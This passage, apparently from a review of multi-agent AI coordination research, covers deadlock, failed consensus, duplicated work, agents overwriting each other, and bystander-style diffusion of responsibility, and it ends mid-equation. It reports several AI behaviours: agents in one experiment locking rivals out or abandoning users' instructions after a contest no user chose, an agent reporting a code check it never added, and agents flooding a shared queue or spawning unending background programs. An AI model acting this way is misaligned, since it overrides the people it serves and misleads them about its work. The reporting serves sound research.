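The claim that messages make deadlock worse comes from the first version of the paper, in which GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% when it could send messages. Claude's rate went from 55% to 60%, and Grok's fell from 70% to 60%. The current version concludes only that one round of messages is not enough, but several rounds can be. Llama's rate did rise with one round, from 76.7% to 93.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

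Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. Seeing no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%, so the experiment cannot show that three rounds of messages are safer than five, or that either is safe enough for a real rescue. The researchers tried the longer discussions and the new instructions only on Gemini, which had the most room to improve. Developers have since replaced all five models with stronger ones, which may reason better about their neighbours but may still reason alike.

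The main test for deadlock is also stricter than Coffman's definition in that it requires every philosopher to hold a fork, and looser in that any of them could still release it on the next step. Because the run stops before anyone can do so, the figures measure how often a team enters a circular wait but give little evidence of whether it would have got out.

When the group grew from five philosophers to ten, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari treat a larger group as one of three ways to reduce deadlock. But the deadlock rate for random play also fell, from 13.3% to 0%, because ten players are less likely than five to end up with exactly one fork each. At least part of the improvement therefore comes from the structure of the problem, and the result is no reason to expect large teams to coordinate better in general.

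### Stalled agreement

Agents can also stall when none of them holds anything the others need. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a starting number between 0 and 50. The group had 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. This should have been easy, because no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another and every message reached everyone. Of 600 runs with only honest agents, 41.6% ended in a valid agreement, and most of the rest ran out of time. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%.

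The agents had to converge by discussion because they had no rule such as "everyone adopts the lowest starting number", which would have produced agreement after one exchange. Suspicion made agreement harder. With no saboteurs present, the larger of the two models reached agreement in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention saboteurs, and in 59.1% when they included a warning that there might be some. Both models were small (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters), and the larger did much better than the smaller, so these rates probably overstate the problem for leading models.

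When some agents really are saboteurs, classical theory guarantees that an algorithm exists to let the others reach agreement, as long as saboteurs make up less than a third of the group. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the share of saboteurs is well below that. The guarantee covers agents that follow such an algorithm, and agents that are only told to agree may not find one.

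Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) found in *Flag Game* that more discussion does not always lead a group to agree. Each agent saw a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents talked in pairs to work out the country. Groups of GPT-4o agents were most accurate with 16 members. Smaller groups more often agreed on the wrong country, while larger ones more often split into camps, for example one for France and one for Peru.

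Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the split to agents whose piece of the flag seems so decisive that they hardly listen to the others. Suppose one piece in twenty points clearly to the wrong country. The chance that no agent holds such a piece is 81% in a group of 4, 44% in a group of 16, and only 4% in a group of 64. Large groups therefore usually contain firm believers on both sides, and neither side can convert the other. This explains the camps, but the researchers needed a further assumption, about how undecided agents lean, to reproduce the peak at 16.

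A split of this kind leaves the team without a single answer to act on, but it is not a deadlock, because no agent holds anything that another needs and any of them could change its guess. Pavlova and Tanaka consider it less dangerous than agreement on a falsehood, because some members still have the correct belief.

### Activity without progress

Agents built on language models can also stay active without making progress. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord fell into conversational loops that used up resources. They readily started background programs with no stopping condition.

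A controlled experiment shows how such a loop can arise when agents all correct the same error. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) asked groups of 2 to 17 players to choose numbers that add up to a hidden target. The players could not talk, and after each round they received the same feedback, such as "too low by 30". If three players each add 30, the total is too high by 60. If each then subtracts 60, the total is too low by 120, which is further from the target than at the start, even though each player's corrections were sensible.

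The groups of models did not usually diverge this badly, but they tended to overshoot. On average they changed their total by about 1.39 times the error, while human groups changed theirs by about 0.77 times the error. A group that overshot by 39% could still close in on the target, so the models' constant changes to their numbers probably also made it harder to reach. With exact feedback, large groups of people took 11 rounds on average, while several kinds of model group never finished within the 15-round limit. The models were older ones, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small groups of models that were told only "too high" or "too low" often finished sooner than people did.

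In large groups with exact feedback, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game and let the others adjust, which left fewer people correcting the same error. Maini and colleagues found no model that did this in any condition, although further training made one model change its number less often.

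## When agents do the same work twice

Agents duplicate effort when two or more of them do a job that needed only one. If all three drones leave the pad for the person on the roof, two of the flights achieve nothing, and the people on the bridge and the hillock are still waiting. This failure is harder to notice than a deadlock because every agent is busy and each may be doing its job well.

### When a second attempt is worth its cost

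Repeating a job is sometimes the right choice. If a drone's winch jams on three flights out of ten, one drone has a 70% chance of rescuing the person on the roof. Two drones have a 91% chance if their winches jam independently, and a third raises it to about 97%. The second drone adds 21 percentage points at the roof, but it would have a 70% chance of saving someone at the bridge, so it should go there unless another drone already has. Emergency services face a similar choice when they decide how many helpers to alert.

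The calculation changes if the winches fail together. If both jam whenever the temperature is below freezing, sending the second drone to the roof gains nothing. Copies of a language model likewise tend to make the same mistakes.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured how much repetition helps. They gave teams of 2 to 16 agents the same questions, from seven tests of arithmetic, logic, medicine and general reasoning, and had them vote on the answer or debate it. Teams of identical agents improved little beyond about four members. Two agents that ran on different models and had different personas, such as a mathematician and a logician, got 67.7% right by voting, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents.

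Yang and colleagues explain this by counting independent lines of evidence instead of agents. In their model, each line has a probability *α* of supplying a missing piece of evidence, and after *K* lines at most (1 − *α*)<sup>*K*</sup> of the original uncertainty remains. If *α* is 0.3, at most about 24% remains after four independent lines. Four agents that reason identically count as only one line, so up to 70% can remain.

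The figure for identical agents is an average over three models, so the result does not show that a mixed pair beats 16 copies of the best one. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But a repeated attempt is worth more when it can fail for different reasons than the first, whatever the size of the model.

### How many jobs a team covers by chance

Suppose *n* helpers each pick one of *m* jobs at random, without knowing what the others pick. Any one helper misses a particular job with probability 1 − 1/*m*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At least one helper therefore takes the job with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The same is true of every job, so the expected number of jobs with at least one helper is

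*m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

For three drones and three people, this gives 3 × (1 − 8/27) = 19/9, or about 2.1. On average, nearly a third of the flights are duplicates. A hundred agents that choose among a hundred jobs cover about 63 of them, and it would take about 300 agents to cover 95.

A perfect split is much less likely. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that if *n* agents choose independently among *m* jobs using the same probabilities, the chance that no two pick the same job is at most (1 − 1/*m*)(1 − 2/*m*)…(1 − (*n* − 1)/*m*). For ten agents and ten jobs, that is about 1 in 2,800. The limit holds for any model, any shared prompt and any amount of randomness.

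A team covers fewer jobs if its agents all lean towards the same one, and any number of exact copies that make no random choices will cover only one job. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes a related argument about resources that only some agents can use at once. Agents that choose independently at random overload the resource at a predictable rate, but agents that reason alike about the same history tend to act together and overload it more often.

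### Copies of a model choose alike

Of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents, 18 picked the same branch name. If the names had been 30 separate jobs, the team would have covered at most 13 of them, compared with about 19 if each agent had picked at random.

Anthropic saw agents duplicate whole projects as well as trivial choices like branch names. It asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which translates programs, including itself, into instructions a computer can run. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents could message each other. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents in ordinary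 use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same company's models.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games where each player knew that the others ran on the same model but could not communicate with them. The hardest two-player games were those that reward players for making different choices. Several small open models came close to the worst possible result in these games, although they did well in games that reward making the same choice.

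OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, got at least 86% of the way from the equilibrium result to the best possible one in these splitting games. Two copies with the same information and the same rule could not reliably do that, so something probably distinguished them. They may have used their positions as Player 1 and Player 2, though Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies' information as symmetric. The researchers left Luna and the other leading model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, out of the games with four to six agents because of the cost. The open models did much worse in those games, particularly when they had three actions instead of two.

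### Assigned search and free search

The simplest way to prevent duplicates is to divide the work beforehand. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how well one of Anthropic's models finds security flaws. According to a passage quoted in the blog *Phase Shift*, they asked each copy of the model to focus on a different file, to reduce the chance of finding the same bug hundreds of times.

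Agents need precise assignments. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that gave its helpers vague instructions. One helper researched the 2021 semiconductor shortage, while two others ran nearly identical searches on 2025 supply chains.

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a team of 45 agents instead decided for themselves where to look. They found 266 flaws. Separate agents that were assigned sections to search found 21, including 9 that the team had missed, so the two methods together found 275.

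The team's larger total partly reflects its larger budget and wider search. It generated 27 million tokens (the word pieces that models write in) and found about 10 flaws per million, while the separate agents generated 6.5 million and found about 3 per million. Roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the assigned sections. Excluding them lowers its rate to about 5 per million, which is an underestimate because the token count still includes tokens used outside those sections. The separate agents found only 21 flaws, so luck could noticeably change their rate, and Anthropic treats the two rates as comparable.

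The experiment also did not directly measure duplicated effort. An arbiter, itself an agent, accepted only flaws that were new and valid, so the total of 266 excludes repeated discoveries. There is some indirect evidence that repetition was limited, because the team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. A team that kept searching the same places should have slowed down, unless the supply of flaws was very large. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw, which would have helped them avoid repeating each other's work.

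### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Whether agents can divide the work depends partly on how it is presented to them. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler for the C programming language. They had no leader and no way to message each other, and each usually picked whatever problem looked most obvious. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

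At first the work divided easily. Carlini tested the compiler on large collections of small programs, and while many tests were failing, each agent picked a different one to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

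Carlini solved this by changing the test. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel correctly, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the source of the fault. Agents with different selections of files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding these required a separate search for pairs.

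To save time, Carlini also used a quick version of the tests that ran only a random 1% or 10% sample. Each agent's sample stayed the same across runs but differed from the other agents' samples. Sixteen agents running independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests, compared with 10% if they all ran the same sample.

Some duplication built up gradually, as agents often wrote code for something the program could already do. Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. His account covers a single project with no comparison team, so it can't show how much time each change saved. It does show the same agents going from useful parallel work to complete duplication and back as the available tasks changed.

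### Claiming a task

A team that divides its work as it goes often keeps a shared list, where each agent claims a task before starting it. Two agents can still end up with the same task. Suppose drone A checks the list and sees that nobody has claimed the roof. Before A can write down its claim, drone B checks the list and also sees the roof unclaimed. Both then claim the roof and take off. Agents in experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues also claimed the same tasks.

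To prevent this, the check and the claim must happen in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. If two agents try at once, one fails and detects the failure. Carlini's agents claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that managed the shared code, forced the second to pick another. According to course slides from UT Austin, any atomic claim will do. The slides use directory creation, which fails if a directory with the same name already exists.

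A claim of this kind works only if both agents give the job the same name. One agent might claim "fix startup crash" and another "repair memory setup", and both could end up fixing the same bug. Copies of a model tend to choose the same names, which helps.

An agent may also claim a task and never finish it. If drone A claims the roof and then crashes, the other drones stay away even though nobody is helping the person there. Claims need an expiry time, after which another agent can take over. Choosing this time involves the same trade-off as any limit on waiting for a teammate. A common compromise is a short expiry time that an agent keeps renewing while it works, so that its claim lapses soon after it stops. A slow agent may also lose its claim this way, so agents should check that they still hold the claim before delivering their work. AI Engineer's *Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for developers,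 also recommends deciding in advance who will recover work that an agent cannot complete.

Cursor's self-coordinating team of agents used locks, which give one agent at a time the right to change something. Lin reports that agents held the locks for too long, forgot to release them or failed while holding them. The lock covered the coordination file, so a single slow agent could stop all the others from claiming anything. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still got confused.

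Preventing all duplicate work can do more harm than the duplicates. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that Cursor initially required every change to be completely correct before an agent could submit it. A small error could stop the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor relaxed the requirement and accepted that agents would sometimes work on the same code. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour.

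### Making agents differ

If agents duplicate work because they are alike, an obvious remedy is to make them less alike. Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to do this in a game where two agents had ten steps to collect eight items. The agents chose simultaneously and could not communicate. If both chose the same item, neither got it. In some runs, each agent was instructed to divide the items based on what both could see, then take the share that matched its label. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, except where the table lists another.

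| Set-up | Runs in which the agents collected everything |
|---|---|
| Division instructions, no labels | 12.7% |
| Division instructions, no labels, more randomness | 11.3% |
| Labels, no division instructions | 40.7% |
| The same, with a different model for one agent | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| The same, with the items listed in a different order for each agent | 92.0% to 94.7% |
| Labels and division instructions | 99.3% |

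Labels and instructions worked far better together than separately. The labels could be as plain as "A0" and "A1", because they only had to identify each agent's share. Using two different models helped much less, since different models still tend to pick the same obvious items.

Showing each agent a different list was almost as effective as the full method and takes very few resources. Carlini's random selections of files worked in a similar way. But in another version of the game, where both agents had to choose the same item to collect it, agents with labels and no division instructions succeeded in 96.7% of runs when they saw the same list and in less than 1% when their lists differed. Agents that also had the division instructions still succeeded in at least 92%.

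## When agents undo or block each other's work

Obstruction occurs when one agent's helpful act gets in the way of another's. One form is overwriting, as when one drone in the flood marks the roof on the team's shared map as unsafe to land on, and a second drone erases the warning by saving an older copy of the map. Agents can also produce parts that work alone but not together, such as a harness from one drone and a winch hook from another that does not fit it. They can crowd a shared resource, for example by all transmitting on one radio channel until no message gets through. They can also keep reversing each other's work. If one drone keeps moving a floating barrier to shelter the bridge and another keeps moving it back to shelter the hillock, they are in a livelock.

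Obstruction can do more damage than duplicated effort because it can destroy the first agent's work as well as waste the second's. A team may then do worse than if one of its members had done nothing.

### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have long used bots, programs that edit articles automatically, to repair links, remove vandalism and check spelling. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied how often these bots reverted each other, meaning that one bot undid another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. Their data covered 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The researchers concluded that even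 bots designed to collaborate can end up continually undoing each other's work.

The figure of 105 is high mostly because bots edit so much. About one bot edit in 500 reverted another bot, while about one human edit in 13 reverted another person. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that reverts were a small share of the bots' work. Most came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers believed that these reverts had ended after 2013, when the central database Wikidata began to supply the links.

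Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most reverts between bots were not disagreements. The two, both experienced Wikipedia editors, looked up what the bots had been doing. In one case, someone renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old address that redirected readers to it. Months later someone else restored the earlier title, so a second bot, DarknessBot, changed the redirect back. This appears in the edit log as DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's work, but both bots ran the same code and were keeping the redirect pointed at the article's current title.

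When the bots reverted each other in articles, 95.8% of the reverts repaired redirects or links between languages. In about 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that article. Geiger and Halfaker identified only 1.39% of the reverts in English articles as fights, though they thought they had probably missed some.

The two studies also counted differently. In 46% of the bot pairs that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied on the English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted the other at least once, but not necessarily on the same article. Two link-repairing bots can easily do this without disagreeing. Geiger and Halfaker's data also included later years, when bots removed many links that Wikidata had made redundant. In March 2013 one of these bots, Addbot, removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from the English Wikipedia, with the community's approval.

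Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's work. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot shortened every month or two. Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed, although their developers had no real disagreement about the links. In 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. Those two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages.

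Whether a reversal is a conflict therefore depends on whether anything else changed between the two edits. DarknessBot reversed Xqbot's edit after the article's title had changed, but when Mathbot reversed FrescoBot's edit, only the link itself had changed. A developer who counts overwritten changes in a team of agents without checking the reasons for them could mistake routine upkeep for obstruction.

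### Two agents in one program

Software allows a stricter test, because researchers can run the combined work to see whether it works as intended. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program and initially knew only about its own. The features were small, averaging about 52 changed lines. They were also compatible, since the researchers had written a version of each program that contained all of them. But the features involved overlapping code, and even the researchers' own separate solutions clashed in 77% of the tasks.

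The agents worked in separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged program passed every test. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
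| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Pairs of the two strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have more effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks.

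In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, success would fall somewhat even if coordination stayed equally good, because more features would have to work. For example, if each feature independently had an 83% chance of working, two would both work 69% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time. The observed 30% is lower, which suggests that coordination did get harder, but the test was small and its tasks were easier than most.

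Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. These reduced merge conflicts, which arise when both agents change the same lines and the merging software cannot determine which version to keep. The messages did not increase the final success rate, partly because they seem to have mostly prevented conflicts that the researchers' software could repair automatically. Before the repairs, GPT-5 pairs passed 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. After the repairs, they passed 28% with or without messages.

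### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues distinguish between agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build. The agents were reasonably good at agreeing where to edit. Merge conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where the pair exchanged a plan in the first turn, compared with 52% of other runs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. But in one run, two agents successfully divided up the lines and still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

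The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and share exact line ranges, but said little about how the two features should fit together.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up, and changes the existing update function to delete the copy when the price changes. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But if the program has already looked up a price of 100 and the new function lowers it to 80, the program still returns its saved copy, 100.

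To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around real functions from Django, a widely used toolkit for making websites. A script changed how a function worked, for example by renaming it, while an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. Each part worked alone, but the combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short, accurate message about the change, 82% of runs recovered.

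The researchers also tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django that people had already reviewed and accepted. Agents redid both changes in each pair separately, and only 1 of 834 runs showed this kind of failure. Developers and reviewers had probably made the original changes compatible before accepting them, so this result does not show that such failures are rare in practice. The 97% failure rate on the constructed tasks shows that failure is almost certain once one agent changes something that another relies on and does not tell it, but it does not show how common such failures are.

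A good message can therefore help a great deal, even though messages did not raise success in CooperBench. Xia and colleagues wrote their messages from a template after the change was complete, whereas the CooperBench agents had to work out what their partners needed to know while both programs were still changing.

### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had wrong expectations about its partner. In one run, both agents explained their plans clearly, including where one would insert new code, but the other worked as if that code would not exist.

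Broken commitments caused another 32%. One agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not have noticed, because the agents could not see each other's copies. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as failing to answer a direct question about which approach to use. These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs, and another sample could rank the causes differently.

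Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that their changes would conflict if the partner added a section containing both agents' code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and overwrote the first agent's code.

Dividing a task does not make these failures inevitable. In a revision of the paper published in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks, while agents solved three in ten under the same conditions. Weak programming does not fully explain the agents' results either, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could add its own feature alone.

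### Newer scores

Later work has raised the scores considerably. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks were broken and excluded them. The original success rates were therefore probably too low, for single agents as well as pairs. On the other 469 tasks, the best previously released system of equal partners scored 59.1%, and the best released team with a lead agent scored 74.4%.

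The researchers' own system, Relic, scored 79.1% with two equal partners. Relic lets agents turn repeated problems into rules that the surrounding software enforces. For example, after several failures at the interfaces between parts of a program, agents in another project adopted a rule that any change to an interface needs a review and up-to-date test results.

The full comparison does not hold the model constant, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the rules. A smaller comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, on 47 tasks. One agent alone solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a Relic pair solved 28. The Relic pair's lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but its lead over the ordinary pair is large. The ordinary pair solved half as many tasks as the single agent, so the gap between them remained even with a newer model.

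Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, found a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.8. They imagined two programmers, unaware of each other, who each give their own agent a request about the same program. A single program could satisfy both requests, so neither agent had anything to gain by blocking the other, though the two were not quite a team. In the clashing tasks, both requests required changes to the same code, and combining two separate solutions always failed. In the complementary tasks, the two parts had to connect.

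| Set-up | Clashing tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| The same, but told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with free messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

Telling the agents about each other, or letting them exchange messages, made little difference. Showing each agent the other's request brought success close to the single agent's level, which suggests that the agents could coordinate fairly well once they knew what the other was trying to do. Agents that could exchange messages were able to ask about this, but they usually did not learn enough from those messages.

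Across the set-ups where agents worked at the same time, both halves of the work passed their own tests in 58% of the failures on clashing tasks. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the halves merged cleanly but did not work because they were inconsistent on something like a name or the data format.

Taking turns also recovered most of the loss, because the second agent could see what the first had written. But Mediratta and colleagues classified 23% of the handovers on clashing tasks as overwrites, in which the second agent wrote over the first agent's work. After an overwrite, the first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when no overwrite occurred. Giving agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. Turns also become impractical in large teams, because the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other ninety-nine.

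### Large teams that merge their work

In an Anthropic experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents worked on a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured what share of proposed changes made it into the shared program and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

The share of changes that teams merged fell as the teams grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Agents worked on the same files, and when their changes conflicted, as they often did, the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while sharing a substantial amount of code.

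When a project divides neatly, agents can sensibly avoid obstructing each other by keeping to separate files. This helps less with a game, where combat, maps and characters have to work together, and it does not settle what to build. Sonnet 5's result is more encouraging, although merged changes are not necessarily good. All the games were poor. They did not run at a playable speed, and their controls were hard to understand. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

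Some of the progress may also come from better use of tools. The revised CooperBench paper lists trouble with version control, the software that tracks and merges changes, as one reason that pairs of agents fail. An agent that gets better at using version control will merge more of its work even if it understands its teammates no better than before.

### Crowding a shared queue

Agents can obstruct each other without touching each other's work. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

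If a place opens at an unpredictable moment, an agent that asks more often is more likely to get it. But when every agent asks often, the requests mostly compete with each other, and the system uses its capacity to reject them. An agent that slowed down alone would lose its place to the others, so the agents need a rule that all of them follow. Computer networks often use a rule that makes a sender wait a random time after a failure, and longer after each further failure. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but warns that success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

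The experiment is limited evidence about teams with a shared goal, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs through. A team that cared equally about every job would have less reason to race. It could still flood the queue if each agent thought its own jobs were urgent and could not see how many others were asking.

### Agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic told three agents to each translate the same program into a different language. Their goals conflicted, but the experiment is still relevant to obstruction because all the agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, when each was just following its own instructions.

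Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not settle within the four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, the newest of these, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. But some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a truce only after one agent had won by force.

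The agents often reached a truce after they recognised that the others had different instructions and no hostile intent. Many then repaired the damage and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they settled the dispute themselves with a contest to see which version ran best. The losers gave up their users' original instructions, though no user had chosen the result.

An agent on a real team could make the same mistake when its work disappears. Du and colleagues cite a case from the AI company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its helper agents of interfering. It then told its research advisers to read the code without changing it.

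A record of who changed what, and why, can make such suspicions easier to check. The English Wikipedia requires bots to leave a short note with each edit, and these notes helped Geiger and Halfaker tell routine maintenance from fights. But a note records only what a bot's developer meant it to do, so Cyberbot II's notes still read "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was deleting references.

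## When everyone leaves the problem to someone else

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when members of a group fail to do something that each would have done alone. Suppose the three drones, on the way to their own rescues, all fly past a fourth person clinging to a tree. A lone drone would radio in the person's position, but each of the three may reason that another has probably done so already, and then none of them does. The same uncertainty about what teammates are doing can cause both this failure and its opposite, duplicated effort.

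### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied this failure in people. Each student sat alone in a room and took turns talking over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of the recorded speakers began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent, as if having an epileptic seizure. The students could not find out what any other listener was doing about it.

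| Who the student thought was listening | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who expected no other listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear. These two groups had only 13 students each, and a third group had 26. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students had not yet decided whether to help.

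Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why people are slower to help when others are present. The duty to act falls on nobody in particular, any blame for not acting is shared, and someone else may already be helping, so that a second helper would be useless or in the way. An agent that cares only about the outcome has no reason to worry about blame, but the possibility that someone else is already helping matters a great deal to it.

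Going by the table's percentages for each listener, and assuming listeners act independently, the victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut off was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. But help came later with five. Within 45 seconds, a lone listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

Later research confirms the effect on individuals but suggests it is less alarming for victims. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other.

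For *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim. On average nearly 4 of about 16 bystanders did so, and each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. Philpot and colleagues also note that recent work questions the newspaper story of 38 witnesses who watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing. That story prompted the original research on bystanders.

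The footage cannot show whether each bystander would have been more willing to help if alone. It was also filmed on streets, where people can see who is already helping. Software agents that work in separate copies of a project are more like the students at the intercom, who could not see whether anyone else was helping.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), Diekmann modeled this situation as a game. Each of *n* players decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to help. A player who helps loses *c*. If at least one player helps, everyone gains *b*, which is more than *c*. If nobody helps, nobody gains anything.

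The game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one player helps and the rest do not. Symmetric agents have no way to pick one of these, so they need a rule that all of them can follow. Suppose each holds back with probability *q*. A player that helps gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player that holds back gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others hold back too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise every player would switch to the better one. This gives

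*q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*,

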